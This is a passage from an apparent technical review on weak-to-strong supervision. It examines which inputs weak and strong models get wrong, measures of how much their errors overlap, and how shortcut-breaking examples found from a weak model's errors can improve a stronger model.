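The full networks also did badly on the images affected by pruning, classifying about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. Some of this gap arises because Hooker and colleagues chose images for which the full and pruned networks most often predicted different labels, so at least one set's most common prediction had to be wrong. Their survey is better evidence. They asked 85 participants to describe 1,230 images without telling them which ones pruning had affected.

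| Participants' description | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Requires telling apart very similar classes | 44% | 9% |
| Shows several objects that could each supply the label | 59% | 40% |
| Label is wrong, or the image has too little information | 20% | 9% |
| Shows the object in an abstract form, such as a cartoon | 6% | 3% |
| Blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted | 14% | 14% |

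The largest difference was in fine distinctions, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a disproportionate number of the affected images also had uncommon attributes. Hooker and colleagues concluded that full networks use most of their capacity to represent such cases. But many of the affected images were also ambiguous. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, a full network may score better only because it has learned which object the labellers usually named.

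### Images on which better networks do worse

In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) plotted each image's accuracy profile, a curve that gives the probability of a correct answer from networks at each level of overall accuracy. They varied the networks' accuracy by stopping training at different times and kept network size the same.

Even poor networks classify some images correctly, so accuracy on those images stays near 1 across the whole range of networks. On some other images it stays near 0, and on many it rises in step with the networks' overall accuracy. On a noticeable share of images, however, accuracy falls over part of the range as networks improve. For example, weaker networks gave a photograph of a Dalmatian with a football the correct label, "Dalmatian", while better ones also recognized the ball and were less likely to choose that label.

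Kaplun and colleagues collected 1,000 such images into a test set called CIFAR-10-Neg. When a network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images rose from 60% to 80%, its accuracy on this set fell by about 20 points. They used only images that CLIP, a large pretrained model, had classified correctly, to keep out mislabelled and ambiguous ones. They selected the images with one network design, and accuracy also fell for a second design. Because they searched for the most extreme cases, the set shows that these reversals exist but not how common they are. The reversals contradict the simplest item response model, in which a more able model has a better chance of answering every question correctly.

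The reversals almost disappeared when Kaplun and colleagues started with networks pretrained on ImageNet. This matters for weak-to-strong training because the strong student is always pretrained. Pretraining does not remove every reversal, though, since Zhong and colleagues found some in BERT models, which were also pretrained. The studies also differ in that Kaplun and colleagues varied training time, while Zhong and colleagues varied model size.

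### Language models and question difficulty

Much of the recent evidence on language models compares their errors with ratings of each question's difficulty. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. They scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on human participants' estimates of how many people would fail it. Every model's accuracy fell as the questions got harder.

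However, accuracy was far from perfect on the easy questions, and no LLaMA model reached 60% even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. One exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. These models are now old, and the study left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques.

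*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another study with the same lead researcher, rated difficulty by what a question requires. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as the logical reasoning or scientific knowledge needed. These ratings do not depend on the errors of the models under test, so they largely avoid the circularity of many difficulty scores. For each of 15 models, the study predicted success on new questions from the ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the prediction was higher for the right one about 84% of the time, in an average weighted towards the more accurate models. Small models were less predictable, so the link between difficulty and error is weakest for the models most like a weak supervisor. Larger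 models had an advantage mostly in knowledge, while training to reason step by step improved logic and mathematics even in some small models.

Newer models answer many of the same questions correctly. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 3,076 medical questions to a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers. The larger models were 8.7 percentage points more accurate on average. All twelve models were right on the same 47% of the questions. If their errors had been unrelated, models with the same accuracies would all have been right on only about 8%.

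All twelve models were marked wrong on the same 107 questions. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 check the official answers, and it judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Many of the apparently hardest questions may therefore have doubtful official answers.

The larger models' advantage varied with the type of question. It was 13.4 points on MedBullets, a set of clinical cases written for exam preparation, but only 1.3 points on PubMedQA, which asks whether a study's abstract supports a conclusion. Some PubMedQA questions depend on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe", and a more capable model has little advantage if the label is a matter of convention. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from the three datasets where this was possible, the average gap grew from 10.1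 to 13.4 points. Multiple-choice tests let a small model get some questions right by guessing, which may partly hide how much its errors concentrate on hard questions.

### Where human and model difficulty diverge

Questions that are harder for people are not always harder for models. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that models ranging from under 10 billion to over 30 billion parameters generally become less accurate on trivia as its rated difficulty rises. But in *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic linguistics, the median accuracy was 58% on easy questions, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pooled results on the automatic marking of short answers, found that disagreement among human markers on a question did not reliably predict disagreement between language models and the human marks.

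*The Shared Word* (2026) compared people and models on Dutch word puzzles, with three human judgements for each puzzle. The 32-billion-parameter model Aya Expanse solved 18% of the puzzles on which all three judgements were wrong and 47% of those on which all three were right. The much smaller Mistral 7B solved 8% or fewer regardless of how many judgements were right, with no steady trend. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models in 2026, solved 72.5% of the puzzles on which all three judgements were wrong, so in this test most puzzles that were hard for a human supervisor would not have been hard for a strong student.

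Comparisons between models agree better but need careful interpretation. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that examples easy for a 3-billion-parameter model were likely to be easy for 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and those hard for the largest model were likely to be hard for the others. However, 81% of examples counted as easy for the largest model, so most examples in a random selection would also have been easy for it. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looked for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. The 13-billion-parameter models predicted uncommon styles, such as vernacular and non-standard spelling, better than the 7-billion-parameter models, which fits the finding that small networks lose rare cases first. In one pair, the smaller model was better at predicting runs of tabs in stories, an advantage with no obvious connection to difficulty.

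On the hardest questions, scores can also fall as models grow before they rise. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) found this pattern across 56 models, using sets of multiple-choice questions grouped by difficulty. In one physics question, the model must complete the sentence "heat doesn't flow from". Small models gave the correct option an average probability of 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and gave 29% to an option that would be correct without the negation. The question can mislead only models that can recall the physics, and better models also handle the negation correctly.

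Wu and Lo ranked questions by difficulty using the average score of the smaller models, which may explain part of the initial fall. The very smallest models give similar probabilities to every option, so they hardly affect the ranking. The questions with the worst averages will tend to be those that the somewhat larger models got confidently wrong. The later rise is better evidence because it comes from models that were not used in the ranking.

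How much a weak supervisor's errors concentrate on hard inputs seems to depend on its level of skill. A supervisor that can barely do the task fails on easy and hard inputs alike, as Mistral 7B did on the Dutch puzzles. Its correct answers may also be mostly luck, as a 1.5-billion-parameter model's were in *Stands to Reason* (2025), a study of idioms. A supervisor that has nearly mastered the task may have few errors left apart from disputed or wrong labels. Errors concentrate most on hard inputs between these extremes, if "hard" means hard for similar models. Even then, there are exceptions in both directions. BERT-MINI beat BERT-LARGE on at least 4% of MNLI examples, and GPT-4 still failed questions that people considered easy.

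## How often the weak and the strong model fail on the same input

A strong student's ability to correct wrong weak labels depends on how many of those labels fall on inputs that a strong model gets wrong even after training on gold labels. Two models can often fail on the same inputs without one copying the other, because some inputs are hard for both.

### Why shared difficulty makes errors coincide

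Let w(x) be the probability that a newly trained weak model errs on input x, and let s(x) be the same probability for a strong model. Suppose that the two training runs are independent, so that for any given input, knowing whether one model erred tells us nothing about the other. Both then err on x with probability w(x)s(x). Averaging over inputs gives

P(both err) = E[w(x)s(x)] = E[w]E[s] + Cov(w, s)

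Here E is an average over inputs, and the last step rearranges the definition of covariance, Cov(w, s) = E[ws] − E[w]E[s]. The product E[w]E[s] is the overlap we would expect if errors did not depend on the input. The covariance is positive if inputs that are harder than average for one model tend to be harder than average for the other. It is zero if either model errs equally often on every input.

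The argument comes from software engineering. Engineers had hoped to make systems more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled how such programs fail together. If all the teams work in the same way, the difficulty functions w and s are identical, and their covariance becomes the variance of difficulty, which cannot be negative. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that the more difficulty varies between inputs, the more likely the programs are to fail together. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, so that w and s could differ, and showed that this makes simultaneous failure less likely. A weak and a strong model resemble this second case, so how much their errors overlap depends on how similar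 w and s are.

We can extend the invented example by giving the strong model error rates of 1%, 15% and 40% in the three groups.

| Group | Share of inputs | Weak error rate | Strong error rate | Both err, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 4% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Hard | 20% | 35% | 15% | 1.05% |
| Shortcut-breaking | 5% | 80% | 40% | 1.60% |
| All inputs | 100% | 14% | 5.75% | 2.68% |

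The weak and strong models fail together on 2.7% of inputs, compared with the 0.8% expected if their errors were independent. The weak model fails on 47% of the inputs that the strong model gets wrong, rather than the expected 14%. Because the strong model makes far fewer errors, it fails on only 19% of the inputs that the weak model mislabels and gets the other 81% right.

### Measures of overlap

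Researchers use several measures of overlap, and they can give quite different impressions of the same pair of models. One is the correlation between the models' errors, with each error recorded as 1 and each correct answer as 0. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to split joint error into two terms. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ,

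P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

The second term is the covariance between the two models' errors. Unlike the derivation above, the formula holds whatever causes that covariance, so a high ρ alone does not show that difficulty is responsible.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, defined error consistency to compare image networks with people. It starts from the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong, and corrects for the share expected by chance from their accuracies a₁ and a₂:

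error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

In the example, the observed share is 85.6% and the expected share is 81.9%, so error consistency is 0.21. A value of 1 would require the models to be right and wrong on exactly the same inputs, which is impossible if their accuracies differ. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that the score is always 0 if exactly one of the models is perfect. If the two models are equally accurate, the score can be read as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed consistency. The score is noisy even with 400 inputs, for which the 95% interval in simulations was about 0.2 wide.

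Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, to avoid this. It has the same form as error consistency, but the observed agreement is the probability that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own stated probabilities:

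observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) p₂(option)

For questions with K options, if the models give the correct one average probabilities of q₁ and q₂, the expected agreement is

expected = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) / (K − 1)

Because CAPA uses probabilities, it can also produce odd results. Suppose two identical models give the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on every two-option question. Their observed and expected agreement are both 0.68, so CAPA is 0.

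The simplest measure of shared wrong answers is how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong.

| Measure | Value in the example | Highest possible value there | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the strong model's errors that the weak model shares | 47% | 100% | How many weak errors the strong model could correct |
| Correlation of errors | 0.23 | 0.61 | Whether the wrong answers match |
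| Error consistency | 0.21 | 0.55 | Whether the wrong answers match |
| CAPA, counting only the chosen answers | 0.21 | 0.55 | Whether models fail together or just choose the same wrong option when they do |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 100% | 100% | How often both are wrong |

The example has two classes, so the two models always give the same answer when both are wrong. Even with a correlation of 0.23, the weak model shares nearly half of the strong model's errors in this example.

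### Twelve weak-strong pairs on fifteen tasks

The most direct evidence comes from a weak-to-strong experiment by Goel and colleagues. They paired four weak models of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong ones of 7 to 9 billion, and tested all twelve pairs on 15 language tasks, each a choice between two answers. They finetuned the weak and strong models on the same gold labels and compared their answers on test examples.

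The weak supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy and the strong models 86.3%. Goel and colleagues also calculated a combined ceiling of 89.2%, the share of inputs that at least one of the two models answered correctly. Both models therefore failed on the remaining 10.8%, while only the weak model failed on 10.0% and only the strong model on 2.9%.

| | Strong model right | Strong model wrong | Total |
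|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor right | 76.3% | 2.9% | 79.2% |
| Weak supervisor wrong | 10.0% | 10.8% | 20.8% |
| Total | 86.3% | 13.7% | 100% |

The weak supervisor was wrong on about 79% of the examples the strong model got wrong, and the strong model was wrong on about 52% of the examples the weak supervisor got wrong. If their errors had been independent, both models would have been wrong on only about 2.8% of all examples. Some of this overlap comes from pooling the tasks, since both models make more errors on harder tasks even if their errors within each task are unrelated. The overlap would probably be lower within a typical task, though this may not matter for a student that trains on all the tasks.

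The weak supervisor was right on 2.9% of examples that the strong model got wrong. Goel and colleagues call this complementary knowledge and argue that the usual ceiling, the accuracy of a strong model trained on gold labels, is too low because it leaves out this knowledge. The finding limits how far the two models' errors can overlap and is consistent with the BERT results, in which the smallest model did better than the largest on at least 4% of MNLI examples.

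However, some of the complementary knowledge may be luck. Goel and colleagues found that finetuning a model on a different half of the data changed about a tenth of its predictions. If two strong models with the same accuracy disagreed on a tenth of the examples, each would be right on 5% that the other got wrong, which is more than the 2.9% that the weak supervisor contributed. So a combined ceiling above the strong model's accuracy does not by itself show that the weak model has learned something the strong one cannot learn. Students trained on the weak labels did, though, correctly answer some of the examples in that 2.9%.

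Students also improved less when they were more similar to their supervisor before training, with a correlation of −0.85 across pairs and tasks. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, since the correlation weakened to −0.35 when Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models. Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task, so replacing one small supervisor with another of about the same size may do little to reduce it. The researchers dropped three weak models that were less accurate than the untrained student on some tasks, so the results apply only to supervisors that were at least as accurate as the untrained student on every task.

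### When many models fail together

A developer might try to reduce shared errors by combining several models' answers. Error rates and pairwise correlations fully determine how often two models both fail, but not how often three or more all fail. Suppose that three models are each wrong on half of inputs and that every pair is wrong together on a quarter, so no two models' errors are correlated. All three may be wrong on a quarter of inputs, with exactly one wrong on the rest. Or they may never all be wrong together, with exactly two wrong on three quarters of inputs and none wrong on the rest.

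Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure directly. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with open-ended answers, 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pair's error correlation predicted only 2.3%. Chen explains the excess with a common shock. With probability π an input defeats every model, and otherwise each of m models errs independently with probability α:

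P(all err) = π + (1 − π)αᵐ

As the number of models grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but π remains. This is an extreme form of shared difficulty, in which some inputs have an error probability of 1 for every model. The estimate of π is based on only 17 problems, so its 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine language models that labelled sentence pairs. The average error correlation was 0.39, and all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item in the whole set. At that correlation, nine votes contain about as much independent information as two. In half of the joint errors, the models wrongly chose "contradiction", so these errors were not just random guesses on hard items.

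How often all models fail also depends on the format of the question. On 79 difficult science questions from GPQA-Diamond, Chen found almost no joint failures when the questions were multiple choice. Without the options, all the models failed on the same 10 questions. When there are options to guess from, at least one of many models is likely to be right, even if none could answer the question without them.

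In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. This gap is weak evidence that the models know different things, because 15 models guessing at random would include at least one correct answer on 98.7% of questions. A better test is whether anyone can tell which model to believe. A majority vote failed this test, scoring 84.3%, below the best single model.

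The models' correct answers on the same benchmark also overlapped. There were 95 questions that all 15 models answered correctly, compared with about three expected if models with the same accuracies had erred independently.

### Shared wrong answers

Two models can fail on the same input and still give different answers. If the strong student leans towards one wrong class and the weak label is another, the disagreement is at least a sign of an error. If the two classes are the same, the weak label reinforces the student's mistake.

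In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They found high agreement on two large sets of results:

| Source of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared developers and, on Hugging Face, shared architectures and similar sizes. Manrique and colleagues report a still higher figure for Colombian law, where models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If that average includes questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic, 87% overstates how often models share a wrong answer.

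Models could agree in this way because a wrong option is plausible or because the official answer is wrong. Wrong official answers could also help explain why agreement rises with accuracy, since better models are more likely to choose the true answer, which is then scored as a shared error. The Colombian benchmark had passed several rounds of expert review, but its ten hardest questions still included one with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)" and two that depended on a document the models had not received. A larger model of the same kind could not reliably answer questions like these.

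### Shared training data

The covariance formula assumed independent training runs. If the two models learn from some of the same data, their errors on a given input may be related even after we account for its difficulty. Let c(x) be the covariance between their errors on input x over repeated training of the pair. The full expression is then

P(both err) = E[w]E[s] + Cov(w, s) + E[c(x)]

In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, a mislabelled example in the shared gold labels could have misled both models. This effect would appear in c(x), and the published averages do not separate it from shared difficulty.

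Gorbett and colleagues tested how much shared training labels contribute to shared errors. They gave true and false claims to 15 open models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters and used one set of labelled claims to train probes, simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activations. They then measured how often two models' probes both accepted a false claim. On average, the less accurate probe in a pair repeated about 60% of the more accurate probe's errors. Retraining each pair on separate halves of the labelled claims lowered the error correlation by about 0.04 for one type of probe and made no clear difference for the other. The rate of joint errors did not change. Shared labels therefore explained little of the overlap.

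Separating the labels does not remove the influence of pretraining data, which developers often draw from similar sources. Models from the same company might share more of this data. Among models on Hugging Face, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Goel and colleagues compared a Falcon model built on the Mamba architecture with a Falcon transformer and with transformers from other developers. Among the base models, the two Falcon models were the most similar, with a CAPA of 0.06, compared with 0.02 or less between the Mamba model and the other transformers. This suggests that data and training methods matter more than architecture. After instruction tuning, however, transformers from different developers were more similar to each other than the two Falcon models were.

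Pairing models from different families can lower the correlation between their errors but have little effect on how often they fail together. For one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, yet the share of false claims that the probes jointly accepted was 9.8% within a family and 8.9% across families. For the other type, joint errors were slightly more common across families. Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, and the product of the two models' error rates accounted for the rest. Changing families reduces only the part due to correlation, and a less accurate partner can cancel the gain. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten language-model judges and likewise found that differences in family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

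Whether shared errors come from shared data or shared difficulty is also partly a matter of definition. If a fact is missing from every developer's pretraining data, questions about it will be hard for all their models. We could call this shared data, or treat the data as fixed and say that w(x) and s(x) are both high. The weak supervisor will make the same errors either way, but the first description suggests training a supervisor on different sources as a remedy.

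### How much of the overlap is due to difficulty

Goel and colleagues also compared the answers of 130 language models on two sets of hard questions. They sorted the models into five levels by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to models at the same level from other developers. More accurate models were more similar by CAPA, even though CAPA corrects for the agreement expected by chance given the models' accuracy. If the trend continues, a strong student and a capable supervisor will share more of their errors than today's pairs do.

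Goel and colleagues concluded that question difficulty is not a major cause of this trend, even though better models have fewer easy questions left to get wrong. When they grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly, similarity was nearly the same in every group and rose only slightly among the hardest questions.

The result is weaker evidence against shared difficulty as a cause of joint errors. In the invented example, errors are independent within each of the three groups, so error consistency is 0 in each. Across the whole dataset it is 0.21, entirely because the groups differ in difficulty. Grouping questions by difficulty removes this source of similarity before the measurement, so the similarity that remains within a group must have another source, such as a shared preference for the same wrong option. The test therefore shows that models have something in common beyond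 difficulty, but it does not measure how many joint errors difficulty produces. The difficulty groups also came from the models' own answers, so they are not an independent measure of difficulty.

The results from the twelve weak-strong pairs also suggest that a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the shared errors. On the examples that the strong model got wrong, the weak supervisor was right only about 21% of the time. Since there were two possible answers, random guessing would have been right about half the time. Something must have led both models to the same wrong answer. It may have been a wrong gold label, an error learned from the shared training data, or a feature of the input that usually predicts the label but was misleading here.

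## Shortcuts and the examples that break them

Shortcuts can lead a weak and a strong model to the same wrong answer, even on inputs that people find easy. For example, a model that has learned to identify ducks by the water around them may fail to recognize a duck standing in a field.

### Word overlap in sentence pairs

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied a shortcut in the task used by SNLI and MNLI, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A model could work this out from the grammar, or it could just notice that all the words of the former appear in the latter. They also all appear in "The actor was paid by the judge", but "The actor paid the judge" doesn't follow from that sentence, so a model that relies on overlap gets it wrong.

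Training on MNLI did little to push models to learn the grammar. McCoy and colleagues found 2,419 training examples in which every word of the second sentence appeared in the first. The second sentence followed from the first in 2,158 of them and did not in the other 261, so the shortcut gives the right answer 89% of the time when it applies. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care", which a second simple rule can handle. MNLI has about 393,000 training examples, so a model that got all 261 exceptions wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

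To test for the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. In half of the pairs, the second sentence follows from the first. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right on that half. On the other half, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, and BERT was wrong every time the subject and object had changed places. Earlier research had found that the same version of BERT handled other grammatical tasks well, so McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the failure to the training data rather than to a lack of ability.

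A model with little training is especially likely to rely on a shortcut, because using a simple feature that predicts most labels is the quickest way to reduce average error. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, demonstrated this with an artificial shortcut. They added a number to 30% of MNLI's training examples, and in most of those the number matched the label. Early in training, BERT was right on nearly all test examples with a matching number and wrong on nearly all the others. Average accuracy may not reveal this reliance. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in a regression setting, relying on such a feature can improve performance on data that resemble the training data.

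### Flip rates above one half

A weak model can do much worse than guessing on inputs that break its shortcut. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) report an extreme case in *Learning from others' mistakes*. They trained TinyBERT, a 4-million-parameter model, on MNLI, where it reached 67% accuracy. On HANS, it correctly classified 99.8% of the pairs that fit the shortcut but only 0.4% of those that break it.

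The average accuracy can also be much higher than TinyBERT's. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) briefly trained a network on Waterbirds and recorded its errors on the training images. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs in which 95% of the training images show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land. The flip rates below follow from the paper's published figures.

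| Group | Share of training images | Flip rate | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 88% | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 38% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 13% | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 0.1% | 1% |
| All images | 100% | 5.5% | 100% |

The network classified about 94% of the images correctly but got seven out of eight waterbirds on land wrong. A transition matrix would use a single flip rate of about 17% for all waterbirds, which is far too low for those on land.

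The two groups that break the shortcut make up 5% of the images and 45% of the errors. However, more than half of the errors are on images of waterbirds on water, where the background indicates the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. A model can therefore make many errors on a rare class even when the shortcut works.

These flip rates are higher than a fully trained network's would be, because the researchers chose the length of training to make the errors informative. A network trained in the ordinary way, with settings chosen to help the worst group, misclassified 27% of waterbirds on land in the test set.

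### Finding the exceptions from a weak model's errors

Several research groups have used a weak model's errors to find examples that break a shortcut, without knowing the shortcut in advance. Liu and colleagues trained a second network on the same data, with many copies of each example the first network got wrong. They tried this on four datasets and measured accuracy on the group where ordinary training gave the lowest test accuracy.

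| Dataset and worst group | Share of training data | Share of the first model's errors | First model's flip rate in the group | Worst-group test accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group test accuracy, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% | 72.6% | 86.7% |
| CelebA: blond men | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% | 47.2% | 81.1% |
| MNLI: neutral pairs with a negation | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
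| CivilComments: one of 16 groups of online comments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% | 57.4% | 69.3% |

The gain was smallest on MNLI, where the worst group was only about twice as common among the errors as in the data. MNLI has three labels, so its flip rate of 67% is no higher than random guessing would produce. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets, by 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points.

When the researchers replaced each Waterbirds image that the first network got wrong with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The errors were useful mainly because of the groups they came from, which suggests that the background and the rarity of the class mattered more than the details of each image.

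The method also needed a small validation set with group labels, which the researchers used to choose the training settings. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5%, lower than the 72.6% from ordinary training with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy.

Sanh and colleagues used TinyBERT's errors to train BERT. They inspected 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was confidently wrong, and 86% fitted one of two known shortcuts. In 43% of the examples, TinyBERT had predicted a contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted that the second sentence followed from the first and the two shared at least five words.

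They then trained BERT in combination with the fixed TinyBERT, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to sum to one:

combined probability ∝ P(label | weak model) × P(label | main model)

Training adjusts only the main model, so that the combined probability fits the gold label. Suppose there are two labels and the combined probability of the correct one must reach 90%. If the weak model assigns that label 98%, the main model needs to assign it only 16%, but if the weak model assigns it 2%, the main model needs to assign it 99.8%. The main model therefore learns most from the examples that the weak model gets confidently wrong. At test time, the researchers use the main model alone.

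Utama and colleagues made their weak model by limiting its training instead of its size, training a copy of BERT on only 2,000 examples. They then used its predictions on the rest of the data to train the main model, and one version of their method used the same multiplication. To see where such weak models err, they split MNLI's test examples by whether a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence labeled them correctly. Ten weak models were right on 72% to 77% of the examples the classifier got right, and on 48% to 50% of those it got wrong. Together with the models' overall accuracy, these figures imply that the examples the classifier got wrong made up about 45% of the data and a little over 60% of the errors, so errors were much less concentrated than on Waterbirds.

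In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) trained a simple model that ignores word order and collected the examples that it forgot at least once or never learned, about 16% of MNLI. They then finetuned BERT on the full dataset and again on these forgettable examples. In MNLI as a whole, 31.5% of contradictions contain a word such as "not" or "never", compared with 10.4% of other examples. Among the forgettable examples, the figures were 9.9% and 11.5%, so these words no longer signalled a contradiction. Word overlap between the two sentences is higher on average in the full dataset when the second follows from the first, but among the forgettable examples it was higher when the second did not follow. These averages show that shortcut-breaking examples were more common among the forgettable ones, but not what share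 of the forgettable examples broke a shortcut.

The three methods had similar effects on BERT:

| Study | HANS, ordinary training | HANS, using the weak model's errors | MNLI, ordinary training | MNLI, using the weak model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanh and colleagues | 62.4% | 68.8% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Utama and colleagues | 61.5% | 68.5% | 84.5% | 80.7% |
| Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues | 62.9% | 70.5% | 84.4% | 83.1% |

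Extra training on the same number of random examples raised HANS accuracy to only 63.6%, so the choice of examples did matter.

Part of the improvement on HANS comes from BERT answering less readily that the second sentence follows from the first. In the experiment by Sanh and colleagues, accuracy rose from 27% to 56% on the pairs that break the shortcut but fell from 98% to 81% on those that fit it. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that ordinary BERT could already distinguish the two kinds of pair to some extent if they counted an answer as "follows" only when its probability was very high. Their extra training moved the best cutoff to about 50%. So a stronger model may have the information to correct a shortcut error even when its answer is wrong.

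The results also depend on which weak model is used. When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a model of 41 million parameters, BERT's accuracy rose to 97% on the HANS pairs that break the shortcut but fell to 3% on those that fit it, and to 28% on MNLI. BERT had in effect learned the shortcut in reverse. A weak model's errors may also reveal only the shortcuts that it uses itself. The forgettable examples from the simple model did not help BERT on three other difficult test sets. One of these sets contains only examples that cannot be solved from the second sentence alone. On that set, forgettable examples from a model given only the second sentence raised accuracy from 76.5% to 78.0%.

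All of these methods use gold labels to find the weak model's errors, so in weak-to-strong training researchers could apply them directly only to the small part of the data that has gold labels.

### Whether larger models avoid shortcuts

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also compared two sizes of BERT and of XLNet, a language model from 2019, after ordinary training on MNLI. From the smaller model to the larger, the score on HANS rose from 62.9% to 70.6% for BERT and from 71.7% to 76.1% for XLNet. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested image and language models of several designs, with and without pretraining. Under ordinary training, increasing model size never reduced accuracy on the worst group and sometimes improved it. Increasing the size of pretrained models consistently improved it on Waterbirds and MNLI.

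Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found the opposite under a different training method. They gave examples from rare groups extra weight, so that each group counted equally in training. When identifying blond hair in CelebA images, the smallest network was wrong on 25.6% of test images in its worst group. The largest networks were wrong on more than 60%, even though their average accuracy was better. Without the extra weight, networks of every size did badly on the worst group.

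A large network can fit every training example, so extra weight on the exceptions no longer forces it to give up the shortcut. It can use the shortcut for most examples and memorize the rest. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours whichever solution requires less memorization. In their simulation, 300 of 3,000 training examples broke the shortcut. The features that determined the label were noisy, and a classifier using only them would be wrong on about 16% of examples, or 480, so using the shortcut required less memorization. When half of the examples broke the shortcut, a network using it would have had to memorize 1,500, and larger models then did better on the worst group. On CelebA, training large networks on equal numbers of examples from each group cut the worst-group error to 15.1%, even though this used only 3.4% of the data.

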